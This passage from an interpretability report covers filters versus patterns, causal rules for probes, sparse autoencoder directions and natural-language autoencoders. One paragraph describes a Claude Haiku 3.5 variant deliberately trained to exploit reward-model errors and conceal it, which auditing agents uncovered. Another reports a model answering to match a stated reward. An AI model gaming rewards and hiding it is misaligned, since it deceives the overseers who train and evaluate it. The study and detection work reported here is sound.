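This makes patterns more stable than weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained each of its probes five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.82 for the weights in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B. It was 0.99 for both the converted pattern and the difference of means. The overlap between the training sets raised all these scores, for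 the weights as much as for the patterns.

A stable pattern can still include the effects of other concepts. In the earlier example, the grammatical numbers of the subject and the nearest noun had a correlation of 0.6 and moved the activations in perpendicular directions. The difference of means for the subject then includes part of the nearest noun's effect and points 17 degrees away from the subject's own direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate its pattern. Researchers can try to meet this assumption by choosing balanced sets of examples.

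### How often large weights mislead

Haufe and colleagues also simulated recordings from a grid of 64 channels. A signal related to the class appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each, trained logistic regression classifiers, and compared the weights with the true pattern:

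| Classifier | Correlation of the filter with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.44 |
| Penalty that favours zero weights | 0.65 |
| Ridge penalty | 0.76 |

After conversion, the correlations rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. In almost every repetition, the filters put large weights on the upper right corner, which contained no signal, so a significance test would have wrongly identified that corner as important. Computing each channel's covariance with the label did as well as training a classifier and converting its weights.

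Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that these examples have unusually weak signals. They took real recordings from 38 usable electrodes in a resting epilepsy patient and divided the recordings into two imaginary conditions. In one condition, they added an artificial signal to between 2 and 38 electrodes, at strengths from 1 to 8 times the noise. They then trained two kinds of linear classifier and ranked the electrodes by weight.

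Electrodes without the signal rarely ranked among the top ten, and false positives disappeared when the signal was strong. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives at signal strengths above 4. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights are sometimes a reliable guide to the signal, but that it is hard to know whether they are for a given dataset. They used one patient's recordings and did not vary how strongly noise was correlated across electrodes, although this correlation is what makes a filter point in a different direction from the pattern.

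Their reassurance probably applies less to language models. In Houghton and colleagues' experiment, grammatical class accounted for only 1–3% of the variation between activations, so a probe for such a concept has to cancel a lot of other variation.

### From predictive accuracy to variance

A strong enough ridge penalty turns a filter into the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker use the family of directions

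w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-channel example, this direction is proportional to (0.15 + λ, 0.30). With no penalty it is (1, 2), at λ = 0.15 it is (1, 1), and at λ = 2.85 it is (1, 0.1). As λ grows further, it approaches (1, 0).

Haufe and colleagues nevertheless warn that penalties do not make filters interpretable. Researchers normally choose the penalty that gives the best predictions, and this may leave the filter far from the pattern. A penalty that favours zero weights does not solve the problem, because a filter with few nonzero weights can extract a signal that is present in many channels.

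A penalty can also make the conversion give the wrong pattern. If λ is large enough to make the filter (1, 0), the filter already equals the pattern, but multiplying it by Σ gives (3.27, −0.30). This is because the formula gives the pattern of the probe's output, which now contains noise that x₁ shares with x₂. Computing the difference of means directly is therefore safer when labels are available.

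Fel and colleagues place three directions on a single scale: the filter, the difference of means and the first principal component, along which the activations vary most. Their formula scores any direction v of length 1 by

J_γ(v) = R²(v) · V(v)^γ.

R²(v) is the squared correlation between the concept and the activation's position along v, so it measures how well that direction predicts the concept. V(v) = vᵀΣv is the variance of the activations along v. The parameter γ ≥ 0 sets how much weight the variance gets.

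- At γ = 0, only prediction counts, and the best direction is the least-squares filter.
- At γ = 1, prediction and variance count equally, and the best direction is the difference of means.
- As γ grows without limit, variance outweighs prediction, and the best direction approaches the first principal component.

The result for γ = 1 is the least obvious. Let G(v) = v·(μ₊ − μ₋) be the gap between the class averages along v. For two equal classes, R²(v) = G(v)²/4V(v), and so

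J_γ(v) = ¼ G(v)² V(v)^(γ−1).

At γ = 1 the variance cancels and leaves only the gap, which is largest when v points from one class average to the other. These are the values for Haufe and colleagues' example:

| Direction | Weights, scaled to length 1 | R² | V | R² × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (γ = 0) | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Difference of means (γ = 1) | (1, 0) | 0.69 | 3.27 | 2.25 |
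| First principal component (γ → ∞) | (0.995, −0.095) | 0.68 | 3.30 | 2.23 |

The filter predicts the class best, but the activations vary little along its direction. The first principal component is close to the difference of means here only because the class is the largest source of variation. In a language model, where most concepts account for little of the variance, the first principal component could be unrelated to the concept.

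The formula does not show that γ = 1 is best for every purpose. When Fel and colleagues trained image classifiers not to rely on the background, values of γ between 1 and 2 worked about equally well, and the filter worked worst. They preferred the difference of means partly because it is the only direction in that range with a simple closed formula.

### Reading and writing directions in sparse autoencoders

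A sparse autoencoder's encoder runs the same way as a decoding probe and its decoder the same way as an encoding probe, so the autoencoder learns both a filter and a pattern for each of its features:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc), x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec.

Here z lists the strengths of the features, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. A feature's column in W_enc is its reading direction, which works as a filter. Its row in W_dec is its writing direction, which works as a pattern. Many studies identify a feature by its writing direction alone, but *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) identifies it by both directions.

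The reading and writing directions differ when features overlap. Suppose two features have writing directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. Reading the first feature along its own writing direction would add half the strength of the second feature to the result. The reading direction (1, −0.58) avoids this because it is perpendicular to the second writing direction. If all the writing directions were perpendicular to each other, each feature could use the same direction for reading and writing.

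*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found an average cosine similarity of 0.57 between features' reading and writing directions. The two directions were more similar for features that were more isolated from the others, as this explanation predicts. The match with linear probes is only approximate, though, because σ already removes some weak interference and a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, not to predict concepts chosen by people.

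Liu and Deng's results suggest that reading and writing directions can reveal different roles. In Llama-3.1-8B, they compared reading directions with the vectors for input tokens, and writing directions with the vectors that the model uses to score output tokens. In the earliest layers, many reading directions matched a coherent group of input tokens, such as variants of one word, while almost no writing directions matched a group of output tokens. Matches for reading directions became negligible after the first third of the model, but by the last layer over half of the writing directions matched a group of output tokens. Studying only writing directions would therefore miss what many early features detect.

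In the Gemma 2 models, which use the same token vectors for input and output, the two comparisons gave similar results, partly because the reading and writing directions were also closely aligned.

### Correlated concepts make encoding weights harder to interpret

Giving an encoding probe several concepts can separate their effects, but each concept's weight then depends on which others are included. Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore warn that weights are hard to interpret in both directions.

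Suppose one number in the activation equals y₁ − 0.6y₂, where the concepts y₁ and y₂ each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6. This number is uncorrelated with y₂, because y₂'s correlation with y₁ cancels its direct negative effect. The encoding probe still gives y₂ a weight of −0.6. That weight is right if y₂ affects the number, but misleading if y₂ is only correlated with an omitted concept that does. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of a voxel that responds only to faces. If the probe has no feature for faces, it may give large weights to features of the surroundings in which faces usually appear.

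Penalties on the weights also cause problems for both decoding concepts and predicting activations. A penalty that favours zero weights may keep one of two equally informative inputs and drop the other because of chance variation in the data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend interpreting a model's accuracy rather than its weights. This is sensible for testing whether information is present, but a researcher who wants to alter a concept needs a direction, which accuracy doesn't provide.

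Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of model can separate the effects of strongly correlated brain processes, but they argue that patterns still have an advantage. A pattern may highlight a channel that belongs to a correlated process, but that channel is statistically related to the process under study. A filter can also give large weights to channels that are unrelated to any process of interest.

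### Learning both directions in vision networks

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn both directions for many concepts at once, without labels. They study image classifiers, which compute a separate activation for each patch of an image. Their starting point is a model in which

x = αs + βd,

where s is the pattern, α is how strongly the concept is present, and d is a distractor with strength β. A filter w reads α exactly if w·s = 1 and w·d = 0. In the heartbeat example, s = (1, 0), d = (1, 1) and w = (1, −1).

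Once a filter has estimated α for each patch, the pattern is Cov(x, α)/Var(α), as in Haufe and colleagues' formula. With many concepts, correlations between them can distort this estimate. For example, a patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so the pattern for "car" would include the absence of trees. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore compute the pattern for "car" only from patches that contain a car. They assume that among those patches, the strength of "car" is independent of the strengths of the other concepts, which is more plausible for trees than for wheels.

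The method learns the filters by sorting each patch into only a few groups. It also pushes each filter towards being perpendicular to the other concepts' patterns, for the same reason that reading directions in a sparse autoencoder avoid other features.

A further step, *uncertainty region alignment*, moves each patch's activation to a point where every concept detector is uncertain. Training favours directions for which this move makes the classifier's prediction uncertain too, which steers the search towards concepts that affect the classifier's output.

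In artificial data with three concepts and two distractors, the method recovered all three patterns. Computing the patterns from all the patches was less reliable, even with the true strengths supplied. Without the push towards perpendicular directions, the typical error in the estimated strengths rose from 0.06 to 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 5. These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, as they did in these data.

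Real networks have no known patterns to compare with, so Doumanoglou and colleagues devised another test. They took images that contained a concept and gradually altered the pixels to increase the filter's output, then fitted a line through the resulting activations. In two networks, ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the learned patterns had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the line's direction. Patterns computed from all the patches matched it less well. This is evidence that each filter and its pattern belong together, because the activations moved in response to changes in the images, not because of the covariance formula. It does not show that each pair corresponds to a concept a person would recognise.

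When compared with labelled images, 407 of the 512 detectors in ResNet18 matched a labelled concept, and together they covered 269 different concepts. However, the threshold for a match was low. The area that a detector marked and the labelled area had to overlap by only 4% of their combined area.

Doumanoglou and colleagues use the two directions together to explain individual classifications. In a network that averages its patches and then applies a linear classifier, the contribution of a concept in one patch to the score for a class is proportional to

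(c·s) × (α − α₀),

where c is the classifier's weight vector for that class and α₀ is the concept's strength in a neutral baseline. The filter supplies α, such as how much sky the patch contains. The pattern s determines how much each unit of sky raises or lowers the score for, say, "beach". If s is perpendicular to c, the concept contributes nothing to that class, however accurately the filter detects it.

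## Which causal conclusions each direction supports

The filter and the pattern both summarise correlations between a concept and an activation, but researchers usually want to draw a causal conclusion, for example that a plural subject changes the activation, or that the activation changes the choice of verb. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out which causal conclusions each direction supports. It was written for brain researchers, but its rules apply to any encoding or decoding model fitted to experimental data.

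### Concepts that come before or after the activity

Weichwald and colleagues call A a cause of B if setting A from outside would change the distribution of B. Timing rules out some causes in advance. In the *stimulus setting*, the concept comes before the activity. For example, an experimenter might play a sound in a person's left or right ear and then record the brain, so the recorded activity can't have caused the sound. In the *response setting*, the concept comes after the activity. For example, the experimenter might record the brain just before the person moves one hand, so the movement can't have caused the recorded activity.

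An encoding model therefore predicts effects from causes in the stimulus setting and causes from effects in the response setting. A decoding model does the reverse. The experimenter can randomize the stimulus, for example by tossing a coin to choose which ear hears the sound, but not the response, because the person decides which hand to move.

The rules concern single numbers in the activity, such as the signal from one electrode, and depend on whether each number is relevant:

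- A number xᵢ is relevant in encoding if it varies with the concept, so that P(xᵢ | y) differs from P(xᵢ).
- It is relevant in decoding if it helps to predict the concept even when all the other numbers are available. Researchers often test this by shuffling the values of xᵢ across examples and checking whether the decoder's accuracy falls.

Two assumptions connect relevance to causes. Under the *causal Markov condition*, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, once its direct causes are known. Under *faithfulness*, the only independences in the data are those that the causal structure implies, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. The earlier example of a number equal to y₁ − 0.6y₂ can violate faithfulness, because y₂ affects the number but is uncorrelated with it. Weichwald and colleagues consider such cancellations unlikely unless something in nature favours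 them, but they list both assumptions as untestable.

### The rules

If an activation varies with a concept, the concept may affect the activation, the activation may affect the concept, or something else may affect both. When a coin toss sets the concept, only the first explanation is possible. In the response setting, the activation comes before the response, so the response did not affect it. The activation may have affected the response, or both may have a common cause.

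| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | Concept is a randomised stimulus | Concept is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | Effect of the concept | Inconclusive |
| No | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Not tested | No | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
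| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither | Neither |

Taken alone, only encoding with a randomised stimulus gives a clear causal answer whether or not the number is relevant. In the response setting, encoding can rule out a number as a cause but can't confirm that it is a cause. Decoding alone is inconclusive in both settings.

### Why decoding alone is inconclusive

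A small example shows how a number can help a decoder without being an effect of the stimulus. Let the stimulus S be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let x₂ be a background fluctuation that is also +1 or −1, independently of S. A second recorded number adds them: x₁ = S + x₂. The causal graph is

S → x₁ ← x₂.

If x₁ is 2 or −2, it determines S. Half the time x₁ is 0, which gives no information about S, so the decoder's accuracy from x₁ alone is 75%. With both numbers, the decoder can compute S = x₁ − x₂ and is always right. The fluctuation x₂ is therefore relevant in decoding, although the stimulus does not affect it and x₂ alone would give only 50% accuracy. Here x₂ has the same role as Haufe and colleagues' noise-cancelling channel, but this argument also covers nonlinear decoders.

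A decoder can also miss real effects. In the graph S → x₁ → x₂, where x₂ is now a noisy copy of x₁, the stimulus affects both numbers. A decoder that already has x₁ gains nothing from x₂, so x₂ is irrelevant in decoding.

Adding an encoding model resolves both examples. In the first, it shows that x₂ does not vary with the stimulus. A number that matters only for decoding must affect other recorded numbers or share a cause with them, and Weichwald and colleagues say it provides "brain state context". They consider such numbers useful because an encoding model alone would not reveal these connections. Other researchers had called them confounds and treated them as a weakness of decoding. In the second example, x₂ is relevant only in encoding, so the stimulus must affect it through x₁.

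Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to EEG recordings from 17 people who alternated between resting and planning to reach for a target. They measured the strength of the 8–14 Hz rhythm in six components of the signal. All six varied with the instruction to rest or plan, but only two, from sensorimotor and visual areas, improved decoding of the instruction when the decoder already had the other five. They concluded that the instruction directly affected at least one of these two components and affected the other four only indirectly.

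"Direct" here means only that no other recorded component comes between the instruction and its effect. The conclusion about indirect effects depends on finding no improvement in decoding, but more data might reveal one. Weichwald and colleagues accepted a component as irrelevant if its p-value was above 0.10, and one of the four only just passed, at 0.126. Rest also came before planning in every trial, so they controlled the instruction but did not randomise it.

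### Applying the rules to a network

For a network, a property of the input is a stimulus and the network's own output is a response. Researchers can choose the input freely, so the stimulus setting is easier to arrange than it is with a brain. For example, they can give BERT "The man with the children ___ at us" and then change "man" to "men". BERT always computes the same activation for the same sentence, so the edit must have caused any difference in the activation at the gap.

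The effect of replacing "man" with "men" in a single pair may be partly specific to those words. Averaging over many pairs of nouns leaves mainly the effect that plural nouns have in common. The result is a difference of means, as in the previous section, but here it estimates a causal effect.

Ordinary text does not support this conclusion, because nobody has randomised the concept, and an encoding probe like that of Shen and colleagues may credit it with the effects of omitted features. *ICON decomposition* (2026) avoids this problem in synthetic images by defining a concept's true share of the variance through intervention:

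share(y) = Var(E[x | do(y)]) / Var(x).

Here do(y) means that the researcher sets the concept and lets everything else vary as usual, and x is the activation with all its numbers put on the same scale. In a test with 100 concepts, 85 had no causal path to the image, so their true share was zero. Sixty of these were correlated concepts, and an encoding probe fitted without intervention could wrongly assign them a nonzero share.

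The combined rules are less useful within a single layer. A layer computes the numbers for one token in parallel, so none of them causes another, and the distinction between direct and indirect effects has little meaning. The rules can also misclassify effects. If two numbers are exact copies, adding one to a decoder that already has the other doesn't improve its predictions, so the rules would classify both as indirect effects, each acting through the other. Exact copies violate the faithfulness assumption, and networks are more likely than natural systems to come close to violating it because they often store the same information in several directions.

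Even a perfect experiment with randomised inputs shows only that the concept affects the activation. For the model to use the concept, the activation must also affect the output, and neither direction of prediction tests this.

### A dominant concept that the output ignores

A network with two input properties is enough to prove this. Let a and b be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network computes the activation

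x = (10a, b)

and then outputs its second number, b.

| Measure | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a decoding probe | 100% | 100% |
| Variance explained by an encoding probe | 100/101, or 99.0% | 1/101, or 1.0% |
| Effect on the output of reversing the concept's number | None | Output reverses |

The first number has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, so a accounts for almost all the variation in the activation. Both concepts can be decoded perfectly from the activation, but the network uses only b.

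Better probes or more data would not show which concept the network uses. Imagine a second network that computes the same activation but outputs a, by dividing the activation's first number by 10. The inputs and activations are the same in both networks, so any probe fitted to them gets the same weights and score, in either direction, even though the first network uses only b and the second uses only a. A researcher cannot tell the networks apart from the concepts and activations alone, and also needs information about what happens downstream, from the later weights, the outputs or an intervention.

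In the first network, the concept a affects the activation and the activation affects the output, but a has no effect on the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) warns that this failure of transitivity makes it hard to interpret the relation between parts of a network that are not directly connected. To show that a model uses a concept, an experiment therefore has to alter the part of the activation that the concept changes. It is not enough to find that the concept changes the activation and that replacing the whole activation changes the output.

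A concept's share of the variance can also change when the computation stays the same. Suppose a network outputs a + b. It could store (a, b) and add the two numbers, or store (10a, b) and multiply the first by 0.1 before adding. The outputs are identical for every input, but a's share of the variance is 50% in the first case and 99% in the second. Rescaling the stored numbers to have the same variance, as Houghton and colleagues did, would bring a's share back to 50%. But its share would also be 50% in the network whose output ignores a, so even after rescaling, variance doesn't measure how much a network uses a concept.

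Training can produce similar mismatches. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to output an easy and a hard property. The easy one explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one about 5%. The gap narrowed when they trained the network on the hard property first, so a concept's share of variance depends partly on when the network learned it. At most two dimensions of that layer could affect the two outputs, so variation in the rest had no influence on behaviour.

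Lampinen and colleagues point out that variance affects how far a researcher must move an activation to change the system's behaviour. In the network that stores (10a, b) and outputs a + b, reversing a requires moving the first number by 20, while reversing b requires moving the second by only 2.

In some trained networks, too, decodable concepts seem to matter little. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) found that removing the directions for nesting depth barely affected accuracy in small transformers that had learned to match brackets. However, further tests suggested that the attention step does draw on such directions.

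### Decoding the model's own output

Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that a decoder can serve as a model of the brain's processing only if it runs in the causal direction, from brain activity to behaviour. A decoder that predicts the stimulus runs in the opposite direction, as does a probe that uses BERT's activations to predict whether the subject of the input sentence is plural. A probe that predicts which verb BERT will output runs in the same direction as the downstream layers, so it could be a simplified model of them. A linear probe would be a crude model because those layers are nonlinear.

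Encoding has a similar limitation. An encoding model of a sensory system runs in the causal direction, but Kriegeskorte and Douglas say it should start from the raw images or sounds. A probe that predicts BERT's activations from labels such as part of speech leaves out how the labels are computed from the sentence.

Predicting the output differs from predicting the correct answer only on inputs the model gets wrong, so a probe for the output needs to be tested on enough of them.

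Changing the target in this way moves the analysis into the response setting, which helps with the network that stores (10a, b) and outputs b. When a and b are independent, the first number is independent of the output, so the rules correctly exclude it as a cause. If a and b agree in 80% of the inputs, the first number predicts the output with 80% accuracy, but it adds nothing once the second number is known, so the combined rules still show that it is not a direct cause.

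If the researcher records only the first number, it is relevant in both encoding and decoding, and the rules give an inconclusive result. Recordings from real networks are often incomplete in this way. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that the region under study may not lie on every path from input to output. In BERT, later layers can use the activation at "man" as well as the activation at the gap, so recording only the activation at the gap may miss the number that determines the verb.

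*MINT*, a toolbox for analysing brain recordings, measures how much of the information in neural activity is about both the stimulus and the subject's choice. This "intersection information" would be zero for *a* in the network that outputs *b*. But suppose the network stores a second copy of *b* and its output depends only on that copy. The first copy has just as much information about the stimulus and the output, even though changing it would not affect the output.

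*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that refuse some requests. Activations at one layer may predict refusal only because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both. The prediction shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but a claim that the layer influences refusal needs an experiment that changes its activations.

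An experiment on monkeys shows how much the response setting can leave unresolved. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity in two visual areas while monkeys judged motion or shape. Choice probability, which is 0.5 when activity is unrelated to the monkey's choice, was 0.521 for high-frequency activity (70–150 Hz) and 0.526 for a lower band (30–70 Hz), so the two bands predicted choices about equally well.

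The researchers then used a drug to stop the local neurons from firing. The monkeys' judgements became less accurate, so these areas contributed to the decision. Choice probability fell to 0.501 in the high band but remained at 0.521 in the low band. The low-band activity still predicted choices when the local neurons could no longer influence them, so the link was probably not causal. The high-band result fits a causal role but doesn't prove one, because silencing the neurons could also have removed a correlation caused by feedback from the decision.

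The same problem arises when researchers ask whether a language model has settled on an answer before it writes out its reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters questions with two possible answers. They recorded the activation at the last token before the reasoning began and used a difference of means to predict the model's final answer. On questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, the AUC was at least 0.988 for every model. It ranged from 0.808 to 0.961 on sports questions and from 0.688 to 0.878 on logical deduction. The models generally benefited most from written reasoning on logical deduction, which may explain why those answers were harder to predict in advance.

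These scores alone do not show that the early activation determines the answer. An odd detail in a question could affect the early activation and also lead the model to the same answer later, through its written reasoning. Cox and colleagues therefore tested causal influence as a separate hypothesis, by changing the activations.

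## Generating activations from descriptions and running the model on them

The encoding probes described so far use regression to predict activations from labels such as part of speech or speaker. Other methods generate an activation from a fuller description of the input or of the activation itself, such as a string of symbols or a paragraph of English. Researchers can then replace the real activation with the generated one and run the network's later layers on it.

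Generating an activation is a stricter test than predicting a label. A generated BERT activation can be wrong in any of its 768 values, whereas a probe for grammatical number only has to choose between singular and plural. Running the model on the generated activation also shows whether it contains the information that later layers use, which variance explained does not measure.

For example, the small network in the previous section stores (10a, b) and outputs b. If a description gives only a, the activations rebuilt from it capture 99% of the variance, but the network then runs on (10a, 0) and always outputs 0. If the description gives only b, the rebuilt activations capture 1% of the variance, but every output is correct.

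### Predicting a neuron's activity from a sentence

The first large study of this kind, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), predicted the activity of single neurons in GPT-2 XL, one number at a time. GPT-4 received passages with a neuron's activity on each token and wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week". It then received the explanation and passages without the activity, and estimated how active the neuron would be on each token. The score is the correlation between the estimated and real activity.

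*Simulation scoring* is an encoding test in which the concept is a phrase. An encoding probe learns from data how each label affects the activation, whereas GPT-4 had to predict the neuron's activity from the phrase's wording alone.

Only about 1,700 of roughly 300,000 neurons (0.6%) had explanations that scored 0.8 or higher. When OpenAI announced the method, it acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote.

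Even the best scores were misleading. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing words that each explanation covered, and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron responded to only 64% of the words that its explanation covered, and the explanation covered only 50% of the words that activated the neuron. The "days of the week" neuron, for instance, did not respond to "Thursday". Among these 300 neurons, a higher simulation score did not mean a more accurate explanation (the correlation was −0.1).

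Each score came from ten passages, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages all contain "2000", so the explanation predicts them correctly. The error shows only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.05%, so this half-wrong explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

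Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identified neurons that affect the output. They swapped neurons' values between prompts, such as two prompts that ask for the year after different dates. On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer as expected no more often than swapping random neurons. Neurons chosen because their measured activity tracked the concept did much better, so the poor results were at least partly due to the explanations. But they found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, which suggests that single neurons were also a poor unit to explain.

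Researchers have since applied simulation scoring to the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. Because a dictionary can contain tens of thousands of directions, they have looked for versions that need less compute. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a smaller model to do the simulating and used it to score a random sample of 400 directions. In another version, often called detection scoring, a language model predicts only whether the direction is active in a passage, not how active it is. This can still show that an explanation is too broad if the passages include cases like "2001".

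### Rebuilding an activation from symbols and their positions

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy and colleagues (2018) generated whole vectors. They studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and compress it into a single vector. A second network, the decoder, produces the output from that vector.

Their hypothesis was that the vector is built from symbols, called fillers, and the roles that the symbols play, such as their positions in the sequence. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r, and the prediction is

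x̂ = M · vec(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ).

The outer product ⊗ multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which gives a table. The model adds the tables for all the symbols, writes the sum as one list (vec), and uses the matrix M to convert the list to the size of the network's vector. Training adjusts f, r and M to bring x̂ close to x. The trained model is called a *tensor product decomposition network*.

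For example, in sequences of two digits, the vector (1, 0) can represent the digit 3 and (0, 1) the digit 1. The same vectors can also represent the first and second positions, respectively. The sequence "3, 1" then gives the list (1, 0, 0, 1), and "1, 3" gives (0, 1, 1, 0). Adding the digits' vectors without their positions would give (1, 1) for both sequences, losing the order.

The products also let a symbol's effect depend on its role. Houghton and colleagues found such effects for words that can be nouns or verbs.

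The researchers then give x̂ to the decoder in place of the real vector. *Substitution accuracy* is the share of inputs for which the decoder still produces the correct output. McCoy and colleagues found that tensor products very closely approximated the vectors of networks trained to reproduce sequences. They were less confident about sentences, because the usual tasks for training sentence representations may do little to make a network develop robust structure.

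A follow-up, *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), used SCAN, an artificial task in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The network was nearly perfect at the task. Substitution accuracy never exceeded 44.00% with roles that the researchers had defined by hand, but it rose to 94.83% with roles learned from the network's vectors.

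The low scores are as informative as the high one because they show that the test can reject a reasonable account of how the network stores its input. The high score is good evidence that symbols combined with roles supply nearly everything the decoder needs, but someone still has to work out what the learned roles mean.

Substituting generated activations is only informative if the generator is simple. A copy of the original network would also turn symbols into activations and match the original's accuracy, but we would learn nothing about how the activations are organised. Pimentel and colleagues make the same kind of argument about powerful decoding probes. A sum of products cannot imitate an arbitrary network, so if it succeeds as a generator, we learn something about the activations. This conclusion is harder to draw when the generator is itself a large language model.

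### From activation to English and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used two adapted copies of the language model under study. The *verbaliser* writes a few short paragraphs about an activation, and the *reconstructor* predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. The verbaliser therefore runs in the decoding direction and the reconstructor in the encoding direction. Together they form a *natural language autoencoder*.

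In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and describes what a language model might be thinking about at the end of it. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict activations from the descriptions. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activations. A penalty discourages large changes in its writing style.

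The fraction of variance explained was about 0.3–0.4 after the first stage and 0.6–0.8 at the end. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 before comparing, so the score depends on an activation's direction but not its length. The squared distance between the original and the reconstruction then equals 2(1 − cosine similarity). *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the negative of this distance as its reward, which ranges from 0 for a perfect match to −4 for the opposite direction.

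The descriptions have led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions referred to that language well before the model wrote anything in it, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

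In another test, auditing agents had to explain why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had trained it to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Agents that could read the autoencoder's descriptions identified the cause without seeing the training data, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on generic text. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned some of the individual habits but not their link to reward models, so the choice of layer matters, as it does for probes.

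### Editing the description and running the model

The reconstructor can also generate activations from edited descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", adjusted the related words, and ran both the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They rescaled the difference between the two predicted activations and added it to the real activation at that point. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

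Adding the difference between two predictions is an easier test than McCoy and colleagues' substitution. It leaves the real activation in place, including whatever the description left out, and any error the predictions share cancels out. When the researchers instead replaced the direction of the whole activation with the one predicted from the edited text, the rhyme in Opus 4.6 did not change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. In Opus 4.6, the plan may be stored at another layer or spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may not have been accurate enough.

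In a second experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and adding the resulting difference in activations increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward.

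Šekrst and Geld (2026) offer a weaker reading of the experiment in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The added vector may work like an extra line in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that this part of the activation affects the choice, but not whether it is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. Even on this reading, the experiment shows use in the sense defined at the start of this report. It does not show that the rest of the description is accurate, because it changed only what the description implied about the reward.

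### Decoders that answer questions in words

Some methods produce text from activations without regenerating the activations. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The training data pair activations with questions whose answers are known from the prompt, such as what a hidden instruction told the other model to do. The trained model outperformed several probing methods on tasks such as uncovering hidden system prompts.

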